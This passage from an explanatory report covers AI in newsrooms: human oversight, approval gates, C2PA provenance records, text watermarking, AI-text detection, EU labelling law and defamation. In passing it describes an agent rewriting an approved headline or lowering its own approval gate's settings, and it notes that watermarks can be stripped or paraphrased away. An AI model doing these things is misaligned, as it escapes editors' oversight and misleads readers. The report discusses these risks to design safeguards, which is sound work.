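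Personalised news poses a different problem because the editor approves one article and software turns it into many. When the same researchers adapted 12 articles for five kinds of reader, the versions kept the main idea but only about 75% of the facts they had marked as essential with a journalist's help. Telling the model to preserve the meaning raised that share by only about five percentage points. As one interviewee said, nobody can read a thousand versions. It would be more practical for the editor to approve a list of essential facts with the original article, and for software to block any version that omits one.

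### When a human check protects the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't provide the protection these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. Officials can point to the person at the end of the process instead of explaining why they used the algorithm at all.

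Green was writing about decisions such as who receives a public benefit, where the person affected can't turn to another provider. The argument applies less strongly to readers of a news site, who can ignore it, but it applies fully to anyone the site wrongly accuses. Weak review is still useful, since an editor who catches only 30% of the remaining errors makes the site more accurate. But that editor's approval would not justify starting to publish automated court reports.

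In a related argument about blame, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

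*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* applies this idea to journalism. One interviewee described a colleague who had to leave her position after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. The interviewee said the colleague had been busy and under stress but was still responsible. Another said that, with their pay and resources, they could show a source for every sentence but could verify only so much. Journalists have good reason to defend personal responsibility, since readers need someone to answer for a story. But a manager who assigns one editor 100 articles a day also affects how many errors get through, and should answer for that too.

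### Authority that nobody decided to give away

In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) review 209 works to explain how a newsroom can lose editorial control without choosing to. They divide editorial authority into the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. They argue that journalists keep the responsibility while language models gradually take over much of the judgment.

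House style is one reason, because polished copy in a publication's own voice normally means that an editor has already worked on it. A model can imitate that voice without checking anything, and a hurried journalist may then check the draft less carefully. Changing the angle of an existing draft can also take more effort than writing a new article, so the model's choice of angle tends to survive. The journalist ends up approving the model's framing, although no policy gave the model the role of choosing it.

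The review explains how this could happen but does not measure how often it does. In *On Controlled Change* (2025), by contrast, journalists in Dutch newsrooms described testing AI deliberately and treating it as a tool to support their work. Reisjå and Løvlie found signs of both. The Norwegian newsrooms abandoned several ambitious AI projects because the quality was too low, which suggests that editors were still in charge, but TV2 also used AI to let an inexperienced intern do specialised work. Interviews may understate the problem, because people can't easily report a loss of judgment they haven't noticed.

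### Giving reviewers the means to refuse

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit that case to public review. A publisher could do a smaller version by giving its editors the same planted-error test as its model reviewers, at their normal working speed and with a safeguard to keep the faulty drafts from being published. If the editors catch 30% of the planted errors, the publisher should publish fewer articles or restrict the subjects, rather than just tell the editors to be careful.

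The reviewer's screen should show the source passage beside each important claim and highlight anything an earlier agent marked as uncertain. Rejecting an article should take no more effort than approving it. If the editor does nothing, the system should hold the article, because automatic publication at a deadline would let articles through unreviewed when the editor is busy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs and countering the mental shortcuts that lead them to accept its output. For example, an editor who knows that the model often reports proposals as decisions can check for that error.

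These arrangements are useless if the agent can publish without the editor. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* proposes that open-source software projects forbid AI agents from publishing anything or approving their own work, and require a named person to do both. One purpose is to qualify for a legal exemption for human-reviewed text. According to the draft, a project that accepts an agent's work unread "has the wording but not the substance". Because these rules are only instructions to the agent, a cautious project would also remove the agent's permission to publish.

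Lecture slides from UT Austin divide such a release into four stages: intent, approval, recheck and receipt. For an article, the drafting agent would submit the exact text it wants to publish, and an editor would approve that text. A separate program, which holds the publishing credential, would check that the text hadn't changed since approval, publish it and record who approved it. The program can detect changes by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved text and comparing it with the fingerprint of the text about to be published, which will differ if anyone has altered even a comma.

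Without that recheck, an agent could get a careful article approved and then rewrite the headline. The same separation should cover the gate's settings. An agent that can't publish directly, but can lower the passing score or reclassify a court story as low-risk, still has considerable control over what readers see.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, users can propose Community Notes, which correct a post or add context to it. In July 2025, X began letting AI programs write some of these notes, but human ratings alone still determine which ones appear.

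A simple majority is not enough to get a note published. The system looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other both find helpful. In X's published method, the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n* is

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ,

where μ is a general average, iᵤ reflects how generous the user is, and fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the formula has accounted for the others. If only people who share a note's viewpoint like it, the formula attributes their ratings mostly to fᵤ · fₙ, and iₙ stays low. Under the standard rule, a note needs an iₙ of about 0.4 to appear.

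This gives many people the authority to refuse. A note that attracts too little support stays hidden, but many good notes probably stay hidden too. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes had never reached the public. AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them, so adding AI writers could easily make the queue longer. Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, so a persuasive error may get good ratings from people of every political view. The method suits optional additions to posts better than a news service, which would have little to publish if nine-tenths of its articles waited indefinitely for agreement.

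### From guidelines to built-in controls

Newsroom managers increasingly recognise that a rule requiring human review is not enough. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. Nearly all the newsrooms still treated human oversight as their main safeguard, but several said their editors were under strain. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI policy at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said governing AI fell to middle managers who were already overloaded.

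The Indian news site Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted work its staff have to review. This addresses the ten-hour problem, and is a rare case of a publisher limiting its output to what its staff can check. Scroll is also introducing News Atom, a system that attaches information about origin, attribution and context to individual sentences. An editor could then see where a claim came from without searching through a long article.

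Other organisations look for patterns across many articles. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI work at the BBC, gave the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, a problem that would be visible across 10,000 texts but not in any single one. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish group JP/Politiken, expects this kind of review to become more necessary as AI does more of the work. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, tests its chatbot every two weeks and negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built it.

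These controls are more promising than a general instruction to be careful because they change what staff see and how much they have to do. The managers did not provide error rates from before and after the changes, though, so the controls' success is still a matter of opinion. Many publishers are also far from this stage. Sharma cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which 57% had no AI representation.

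### Publishing first and correcting quickly

Publishers such as Redazione Zero rely on public rules and later corrections instead of prior approval. This has advantages for low-risk items. Readers can judge the rules, and an editor who doesn't have to approve every concert listing has more time for an article that could ruin somebody's reputation. Waiting for approval can also do harm, because a notice that the water will be off tomorrow morning is useless if it sits in an editor's queue overnight.

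A small site may have too few readers to catch its mistakes. If one reader in 1,000 would report a particular mistake, an article with 126 views, the average at RuntimeWire, would have about a 12% chance of receiving a complaint. The publisher therefore has to look for mistakes itself, and checking a random sample is a good way to do that.

A site that uses a language model could move from approving every article to spot checks, as the Associated Press did with its earnings reports, but for one type of article at a time. It could start where a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct, such as online concert listings, and return to full approval whenever it changes the model or a spot check finds a serious error.

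## What can provenance records tell a reader?

An automated article looks the same to a reader whether an editor spent 20 minutes on it or nobody read it. Provenance records, which document who or what made a piece of content and how it changed, could supply some of the missing information. They can be a signed history attached to a file or a hidden pattern in the wording. If an article has neither, software can only guess from its style whether a machine wrote it.

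### A signed history

The main standard for signed histories comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group calls these records Content Credentials, or manifests.

According to C2PA, the software that creates or edits a file first lists statements about it, such as which tool made it and what edits followed. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, even a single pixel. Finally, it signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.

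To check the record, a reader's software recalculates the hash from the file and compares it with the signed one. If they match, the file has not changed since it was signed. The software then uses a public key to confirm the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list that C2PA maintains.

Suppose an automated local site needs an illustration of a planned library. One agent generates the picture, another crops and brightens it, and a third publishes it. Under C2PA's guidance for developers, the history could contain these entries:

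| Step | What the entry records | Likely signer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | "Created", with a code for media made by a trained AI model | The company that provides the image model |
| Revision | "Opened", with a link to the original picture as its parent, then the crop and the change in brightness | The maker of the editing software |
| Publication | A statement naming the site as publisher, with no change to the picture | The site or the maker of its publishing software |

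A reader would learn that AI made the picture and that the site published it. But an AI agent that crops a picture in an ordinary editing program may leave the same entry as a person would, because the program records the crop but not who asked for it.

The reader also has to trust the later signers to some extent. The published file doesn't usually contain the original picture, so nobody can check the original against its hash. Instead, the editing software checks the original when opening it and records the result. If the second agent used a program that ignores C2PA, the crop would be missing from the history. The third agent's software could still sign the cropped version, and its signer would be vouching for an edit that no entry describes.

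Someone can also remove a file's provenance record and attach a false one. C2PA gives the example of a man who signs a new record for an old video of unrest to pass it off as recent. His signature is valid, so a news producer has to find the original record, with its earlier date, to expose him.

### What happens after an upload

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to click to open. YouTube used the phrase "Altered or synthetic content" there and didn't mention AI.

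A platform can remove the provenance record and still label the post if it reads the record first. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. In a second audit in 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

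The platforms did not cause every failure. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Labeling rules also leave gaps. YouTube displays a disclosure when valid credentials indicate that AI made an entire video, so credentials might not trigger one for a news report with a few generated scenes.

C2PA's remedy for lost records is to keep a copy in an online repository. Software can then find the copy using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance, which survives resizing better than a hash does. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company's images would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as a signed record. The watermark is more likely than the record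 to survive a screenshot but holds less information.

OpenAI also runs a public checker that looks for both the provenance record and the watermark. One sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows a trusted record with the issuer, model and time of creation, but no detected watermark. If the checker finds neither, it does not rule out OpenAI as the source, because both can disappear.

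### Why text is harder

When someone copies a paragraph from a web page, the page's provenance records are left behind, although a downloaded picture may include its own. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, added support for records inside plain text files in December 2025. One method, included in *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, stores the record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Software that tidies text can delete these characters, though, and if someone copies only one paragraph out of ten, it won't match the hash of the whole article.

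A statistical watermark avoids this problem because it is part of the wording. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude also uses a version, which the company introduced to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

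A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software chooses one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes the source of the randomness. It combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to give every candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The full system repeats this as a knockout tournament, with new scores in each round. Three rounds need eight candidates, and most of Google's experiments used 30 rounds.

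Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are the only likely next words, each with a probability of 50%. Half the time, both draws produce the same word and the key has no effect. When the draws differ, there is a 75% chance that at least one word has a score of 1. So in a single round, there is a 62.5% chance that the chosen word has a score of 1, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. Neither word becomes more common overall, because their scores change with the words before them.

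To detect the watermark, software with the key recalculates the scores and averages them:

score = total of all tokens' scores in all rounds / (number of tokens × number of rounds).

Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text averages more. The difference is easier to see in long passages because chance variation matters less. In a hypothetical one-round system, every token is a choice between two equally likely words. With a threshold that wrongly flags no more than 1% of ordinary text, this system would detect about 30% of watermarked 60-token passages but nearly all 600-token ones. The real system needs less text because extra rounds provide more evidence per token. Even so, InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that detection of such watermarks gets much worse below 60 tokens, a length that many headlines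 and social media posts don't reach.

Predictable text also carries less of the mark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so both draws will almost always be the same. A routine news report full of names, figures and quotations therefore leaves fewer word choices open than an opinion column.

Rewriting weakens the watermark because each token's score depends on that token and the four before it. If an editor replaced a random tenth of the tokens, about 59% of the scores would still be intact (0.9⁵). That may be enough to detect the watermark in a long article, but a complete rewrite leaves almost nothing to detect.

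In a pipeline with models from several companies, the watermark can therefore mislead readers about who did the work. If Gemini researches and drafts an article and Claude rewrites it, the result will probably carry Claude's mark and little of Gemini's. Human work can be marked too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own releases could give them an AI signature. That is true of translations, because Claude chooses every word, but proofreading is less of a concern because a few corrected commas rarely leave a detectable pattern.

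Ordinary readers can't yet check most provenance records. Each company has its own watermark key, so no single detector covers every model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, nearly all of the company's current models carry a watermark, but its detector is still in a private preview for approved organisations such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers. OpenAI began extending its marks to text in the European Union in October 2026. Vappingo, a proofreading company, reports that customers who use OpenAI's models through its API have to opt in. That would apply to many publishing pipelines.

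### Guessing from style

AI-text detectors such as Pangram work without a watermark key or an AI company's cooperation. Pangram's makers trained a classifier on writing by people and by models to find patterns that distinguish them. GPTZero, a competitor, relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies through the text. These methods can detect text from a model that doesn't use a watermark, but they show only that the text resembles a model's writing.

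Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors. It used 495 passages by 99 well-known writers, all published before 2022 and so almost certainly free of AI text. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from simple prompts and another 297 after reading five samples of an author's work and being told to imitate it. Each passage was about 500 words.

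| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Pangram's results on plain AI text are very good. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an earlier University of Chicago study that used older models, also found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages and slightly more on short ones. The imitation results are probably a better guide to automated news, because a publisher will often give its writing agent a house style and past articles to follow. Scientific writing was the hardest to judge, and Pangram missed 25% of the imitations there.

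A detector that raised no false alarms on 495 human-written passages could still wrongly flag as much as about 0.6% of human writing, or 60 of every 10,000 articles. Epoch AI's sample also consisted of accomplished writers, and Dathathri and colleagues note that detectors of this kind may more often wrongly flag people writing in a second language.

These error rates make Pangram's verdict on Acutus, the political site with the invented reporter, fairly convincing. The three articles it classed as human-written could easily be AI-written ones it missed. But a detector can't distinguish a responsible publisher from an irresponsible one. Journal Métro, whose staff promise to read and label every AI-generated article, could get the same result as We-News, which invents its columnists.

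### Recording who approved an article

An article with a valid provenance record can still be false. An article headlined "Landfill pollutes creek" could carry a complete, correctly signed record of its edits, including those that restated a laboratory's tentative finding as fact. C2PA acknowledges this limit, and its software checks only that a record is well formed, untampered with and signed by a recognised party.

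A standard record doesn't show whether a person read the article, either. C2PA counts both people and software as "actors", and its usual signature comes from the company that made the tool. But the standard lets others add their own kinds of statement, so a publisher could record an editor's approval as a separate step. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to C2PA, supports this by letting a named person or organisation sign a statement about their role in making a file, in addition to the software's signature.

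For an article about the library, the approval entry could contain the editor's name, the time, a note of what the editor checked and the hash of the exact version approved. Readers could use the hash to check whether the approval applied to the version in front of them, so the public could also do the recheck described in the UT Austin slides.

The signature would prove that someone, or something, with the editor's key had approved that version, but not that the editor had read it. An editor who clicks through 100 articles in an hour produces 100 valid signatures, and an agent with access to the key can produce them without the editor. The key therefore needs the same protection as the publishing credential. For example, the editor could keep it on a device that they have to touch for each approval.

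Publishers could make approvals more informative by recording how long the article was open and which sources the editor consulted. Outsiders learned much more about the review at Acutus from the times in the exposed logs than they would have from the word "approved". But a dishonest publisher could invent these details, since its own software would supply them. Readers would still need an outside auditor, or a leak like the one at Acutus, to find out whether the times were real.

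### ProofPress

ProofPress, an AI-native publication in Italy, tries to certify both an article and the checking behind it. Rusconi's *AI agents and cryptographic hashes* describes its team of 12 agents, which monitors about 4,000 sources and handles everything from finding stories to publishing them. A system called Verify compares each article with sources it treats as certified, produces a reliability report and seals the result with a hash. Readers can open a panel that shows the sources and the verification method. People set the editorial line, tone and reference sources, and supervise the agents.

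Andrea Cinelli, the entrepreneur who brought Verify to Italy, told Rusconi that the system makes news "true, transparent and fake-proof". The hash supports only a small part of that claim, because it can show only that an article has not changed since Verify sealed it. A false article gets just as valid a hash as a true one, and if the verifying agent misread a source, the sealed article will contain the mistake.

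A hash also doesn't show who made it, because anyone can calculate one; showing that requires a signature. And if the publisher stores both the article and its hash, it can replace both, and later readers will find that they match. To prevent this, a dated copy of the hash must be kept where the publisher can't change it, such as with a time-stamping service or on a public ledger. Rusconi compares the mechanism to a blockchain, which can serve that purpose, but doesn't explain where ProofPress keeps its hashes.

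Sealing, combined with independent storage, could help readers detect when an article has been replaced. A public list of hashes would have let readers see that Nicholas De Leon had replaced his mistaken feature on school closures, though not what the original had said.

The panel of sources is probably more useful to readers than the hash, because readers can open the sources and judge the article against them. Rusconi gives no figures on how often Verify approves a false claim. Two large Italian publishers were testing the platform, and they could find out by planting errors in articles and counting how many Verify approves.

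### Honest publishers and deceivers

Provenance records are most useful to publishers who want readers to hold them responsible for their work. Signing a photograph lets a newspaper prove that a version with an altered caption or background isn't the one it published. Signatures can also help the newspaper's verifier trace a picture to the agency that took it.

Someone who wants to deceive can publish without a record or remove one. InfoQ reports that a free program for removing marks gained thousands of stars within a day on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People who run open-weight models on their own computers also control whether the text carries a watermark, so a campaign like CounterCloud could publish text without one.

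A deceiver could also sign everything accurately. The Russian-controlled Social Research Center published its own articles, so it could have attached valid credentials to each one. The credentials would have identified the centre but not the people directing it.

The usual reply is that signing can be worthwhile even if it doesn't catch deceivers. C2PA argues that readers who already know a publisher can use its signature to confirm that a file came from that publisher, while a signature from an unknown source gives them little reason for trust. Kodera (2026) writes in *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine*, an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, that many people first hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but its role is shifting towards proving what is genuine now that generated video can look completely real.

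This argument becomes stronger as more publishers sign their pictures. Suppose that half the pictures of an event are fake and none of the fakes has a trusted signature. If only 10% of the genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned picture has a 53% chance of being fake, so a reader learns almost nothing from the missing signature. If 90% of the genuine pictures are signed, the chance rises to 91%.

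That would also disadvantage honest people without signing tools, such as a witness with an old phone. C2PA says it does not intend to create two classes of media, and it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned material. The calculation also depends on platforms keeping the signatures. As long as platforms strip them, many genuine pictures will reach readers without signatures, even if their publishers signed them.

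Readers can already confirm an article's source more simply by looking for the story on the publisher's own site. Anyone who checked after Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione would have found that the BBC had published no such story.

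## What do laws and platform rules require, and who is responsible?

Publishers can choose whether to sign a picture or record an editor's approval, but since August 2026 Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required them to tell readers in the European Union that AI wrote certain texts. Search engines and social networks have their own rules about mass-produced content. Defamation law, not these rules, determines who pays when a false article harms somebody.

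### Two duties under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives separate duties to a provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one professionally. The provider must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that the system generates. The deployer must tell readers when AI has generated or altered a published text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. Readers must be able to see this notice without special software, so the provider's hidden mark doesn't replace it.

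At Redazione Zero, this means that Anthropic and OpenAI mark the text and Emilio Salmeri labels it. Salmeri may also have a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that builds a generative system for its own use can be both provider and deployer. If that applies to Salmeri, he would have to make sure the text is marked, which includes requesting the mark if a model adds it only when the customer asks.

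The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, courts, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. A newspaper's AI summary of a town council decision and a weather service's AI-written storm warning both need labels. A fantasy novel doesn't need one, nor does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked. Apple's false summaries of BBC alerts would probably not have needed a label under this rule either, because each phone generated its own summary for one reader.

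The label has to be obvious. The European Commission's *Labelling deep fakes and AI-generated and manipulated published text* (2026), the deployer section of a voluntary code of practice, suggests placing it near the headline or at the top of the text. CNET's old arrangement, which disclosed the AI only to readers who clicked on the byline, would not be obvious enough, and neither would an explanation of a site's automation that appeared only in a charter on another page.

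The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a person who uses AI in a personal capacity is not a deployer, and so is outside the rule, unless they regularly earn money from the activity or do it as part of their work. If the owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a post attacking a software volunteer, ran it purely as a hobby, Article 50 would not have required him to label the post.

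### What applies in December 2026

The EU delayed only a small part of Article 50 of the AI Act. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, and kept the main date of August 2. Since that date, deployers have had to label texts and providers of new systems have had to mark output. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, so both duties now apply in full. Texts published before August 2 need no label, but an old draft published after that date does.

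According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), AI companies that sign the code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) and, by February 2, 2027, make their watermark detectors work together. That should eventually save readers from having to try each company's detector in turn.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers. The deployers that signed include a few news outlets, such as the Lithuanian sites Delfi and 15min. Neither xAI, whose model writes Grokipedia, nor the publisher Mediahuis is on the list. Both have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show in another way that they comply.

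National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, while a one-person site that takes in €40,000 a year could be fined at most €1,200, roughly what it would cost to have an editor check 21 articles a day for a week. Most AI-native newsrooms are small enough for the lower limit to apply, so the fines give them little reason to hire an editor.

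### Would a few seconds' approval count?

A deployer doesn't have to label a text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission's guidelines define human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the content on its merits. Cursory approval, spelling checks and automated review don't qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, which is very close to the pipelines described here, an article needs a label if a second AI system reviews and edits it and a human editor checks only the grammar.

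An approval that takes a few seconds would therefore not qualify. Ten seconds is long enough to read about 40 words, but not to examine a news article or check its facts. The typical 44-second review at Acutus would probably fail too, unless the reviewer had studied the article beforehand. Choosing the story is also unlikely to be enough. Ryan Merket of RuntimeWire judged that the Black Hat disclosure was news, but he did so before the article existed.

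If editors read a random tenth of a site's articles, the site can leave the AI label off only that tenth. The exemption from labelling also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. An agent that rewrites an approved headline could easily make such a change. An AI-written newsletter item about an approved article needs its own review or label.

These standards are demanding, but an authority may find it hard to prove that a publisher failed to meet them. Under the code, signatories without established editorial procedures should name the person responsible and describe the staff and measures they devote to review. They need not record the review of each article, so an editor who approved 100 articles without reading them could have the same paperwork as one who read them all. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*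 (Munch, 2026) notes that media companies that already follow recognised editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

The staffing description could still expose a careless publisher. If a site with one editor publishes 100 articles a day, an authority could reasonably ask how the site checks its facts. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemption means. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expected some legal uncertainty to last until authorities began enforcing the rules.

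This exemption does not cover images. If an AI image looks like a real place and would pass for authentic, the publisher must disclose that it is AI-generated, even if an editor has approved it. That would apply to the image of a seaside village that We-News used to illustrate a story about Corsico, an inland town.

Article 50 does not require anyone to review content, so Redazione Zero can comply fully and still publish a false story. A publisher can label every article without reading any of them, which costs almost nothing. The label discloses an article's origin, and the code states that the label is not meant to show readers whether to trust the content.

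### China, California and a proposal in New York

China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, place duties on more of the people who handle a text. CADE's *China enforces new AI content identification rules starting today* reports that they cover text, images, audio, video and virtual environments. AI services must add visible labels and hidden ones, such as metadata. Platforms must verify and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Users who publish AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tools, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains.

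In China, how a platform labels a post depends on the evidence that it is AI-generated. If the metadata identifies the post as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If only the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated, and if the platform finds signs of AI that nobody has declared, it labels the post as suspected. An operator who strips the metadata and declares nothing may therefore still get a label, although text often gives the platform little to detect. China's measures have no equivalent of the EU's exemption for reviewed text, so an editor has the same duty however carefully they review it.

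California's AI Transparency Act regulates the companies that make the generators. It requires them to offer a free detection tool and to put hidden provenance information in what their systems produce. The California Legislature's original *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) made a visible label optional for users. The Legislature's amendment, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

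TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that the act's duties applied to images, video and audio but not to text when it took effect, so it would not have required a mark on an automated site that published only text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a later law, SB 1000, rewrote many of the duties on September 30, with immediate effect. SB 1000 also removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so small developers of publicly accessible generators must comply too.

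As its sponsors presented it early in 2026, the FAIR News Act, a New York bill, would require news organisations to label news that AI had substantially written and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. The bill would forbid what Redazione Zero does. It would also invite a First Amendment challenge, because in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print politicians' replies, partly on the ground that it intruded on the work of editors.

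| Rule | Who must act | Content | Effect of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hidden mark | Maker of the AI system | Text, images, audio, video | None |
| EU, visible label on text | Publisher using the system | Published text on matters of public interest | Removes the duty if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| China | AI services, platforms and users who publish | Text, images, audio, video, virtual environments | None |
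| California, as of August 2026 | Maker of the AI system | Images, video, audio | None |
| New York bill | News organisation | News substantially written by AI | Compulsory, in addition to a label |

These rules will do little to stop covert campaigns, because an authority has to find the operators before it can fine them. The EU does not count a platform that only hosts the operators' articles as a deployer, and it encourages but does not require the platform to preserve labels that others have added.

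### What platforms penalise

Google changed its search rules in March 2024 to ban what it calls scaled content abuse, the production of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The ban applies whether software or people wrote the pages. Google can rank a violator's pages lower or remove the site from its results.

Google enforced the rule quickly. Ian Nuttall, a website developer, was tracking 49,345 sites that month and found that 837 had vanished from Google's results. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, examined the missing sites and found signs of AI text on all of them. On half, it judged that AI had written at least 90% of the posts it tested. In April 2024 Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. That figure is Google's own, but outsiders could confirm that whole sites had disappeared.

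YouTube withholds advertising revenue as well as removing channels. In July 2025 it renamed its repetitious content policy the "inauthentic content" policy and made clear that mass-produced videos cannot earn a share of advertising revenue. Creators may still use AI. In December 2025 YouTube closed Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels that made fake film trailers with AI and by then had more than two million subscribers between them. It had earlier stopped their advertising income, then restored it when they began to label the trailers as fan-made concepts, but they later dropped the labels.

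Facebook's owner, Meta, announced similar penalties in July 2025 for accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work. Facebook removes their access to its payment programmes and shows all their posts to fewer people. In the first half of that year, Meta acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement, but it did not report how many used AI. Since 2023, Amazon has stopped authors from self-publishing more than three new books a day.

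These rules apply whether or not a person reviewed the content. A site that publishes copied articles breaks Google's policy even if an editor approves each one, while an unreviewed report of a town meeting that nobody else covered may comply. This is sensible for a search engine, which can judge whether a page adds anything new but not whether an editor read it. But the rules don't protect someone named in a false article. Such an article can harm that person even on a site with very few readers, if one of them is an employer.

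### A false article that nobody read

Suppose an automated site reports that a school treasurer stole from the school. The writing agent misread the court record, which shows that prosecutors dropped the charge, and the reviewing model approved the draft. The treasurer loses a job offer and sues.

The operator is the obvious defendant, since the site published the statement under its own name. Under American law, the treasurer has to show that the statement was false and about her, that other people saw it, and that the publisher was at fault. Fault is hard to show here because courts usually assess it by what somebody knew or should have known, and nobody knew what the article said.

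The fault she must prove depends on who she is. A private person generally needs to show only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to investigate is not enough by itself. If the story had been about the mayor, the operator could argue that they had no doubts about the article because they never saw it, a defence that gets stronger the less an operator reads.

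The best reply is that the operator chose, before the article existed, to publish accusations without reading them. A court can examine that choice by asking whether the operator had tested the system, how often the tests produced false accusations, and whether the site could have held stories about named people for approval. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. That argument could be used against an operator who switched off a check because it kept blocking stories, but an operator who had tested the system carefully and found no false accusations would have a good answer to it.

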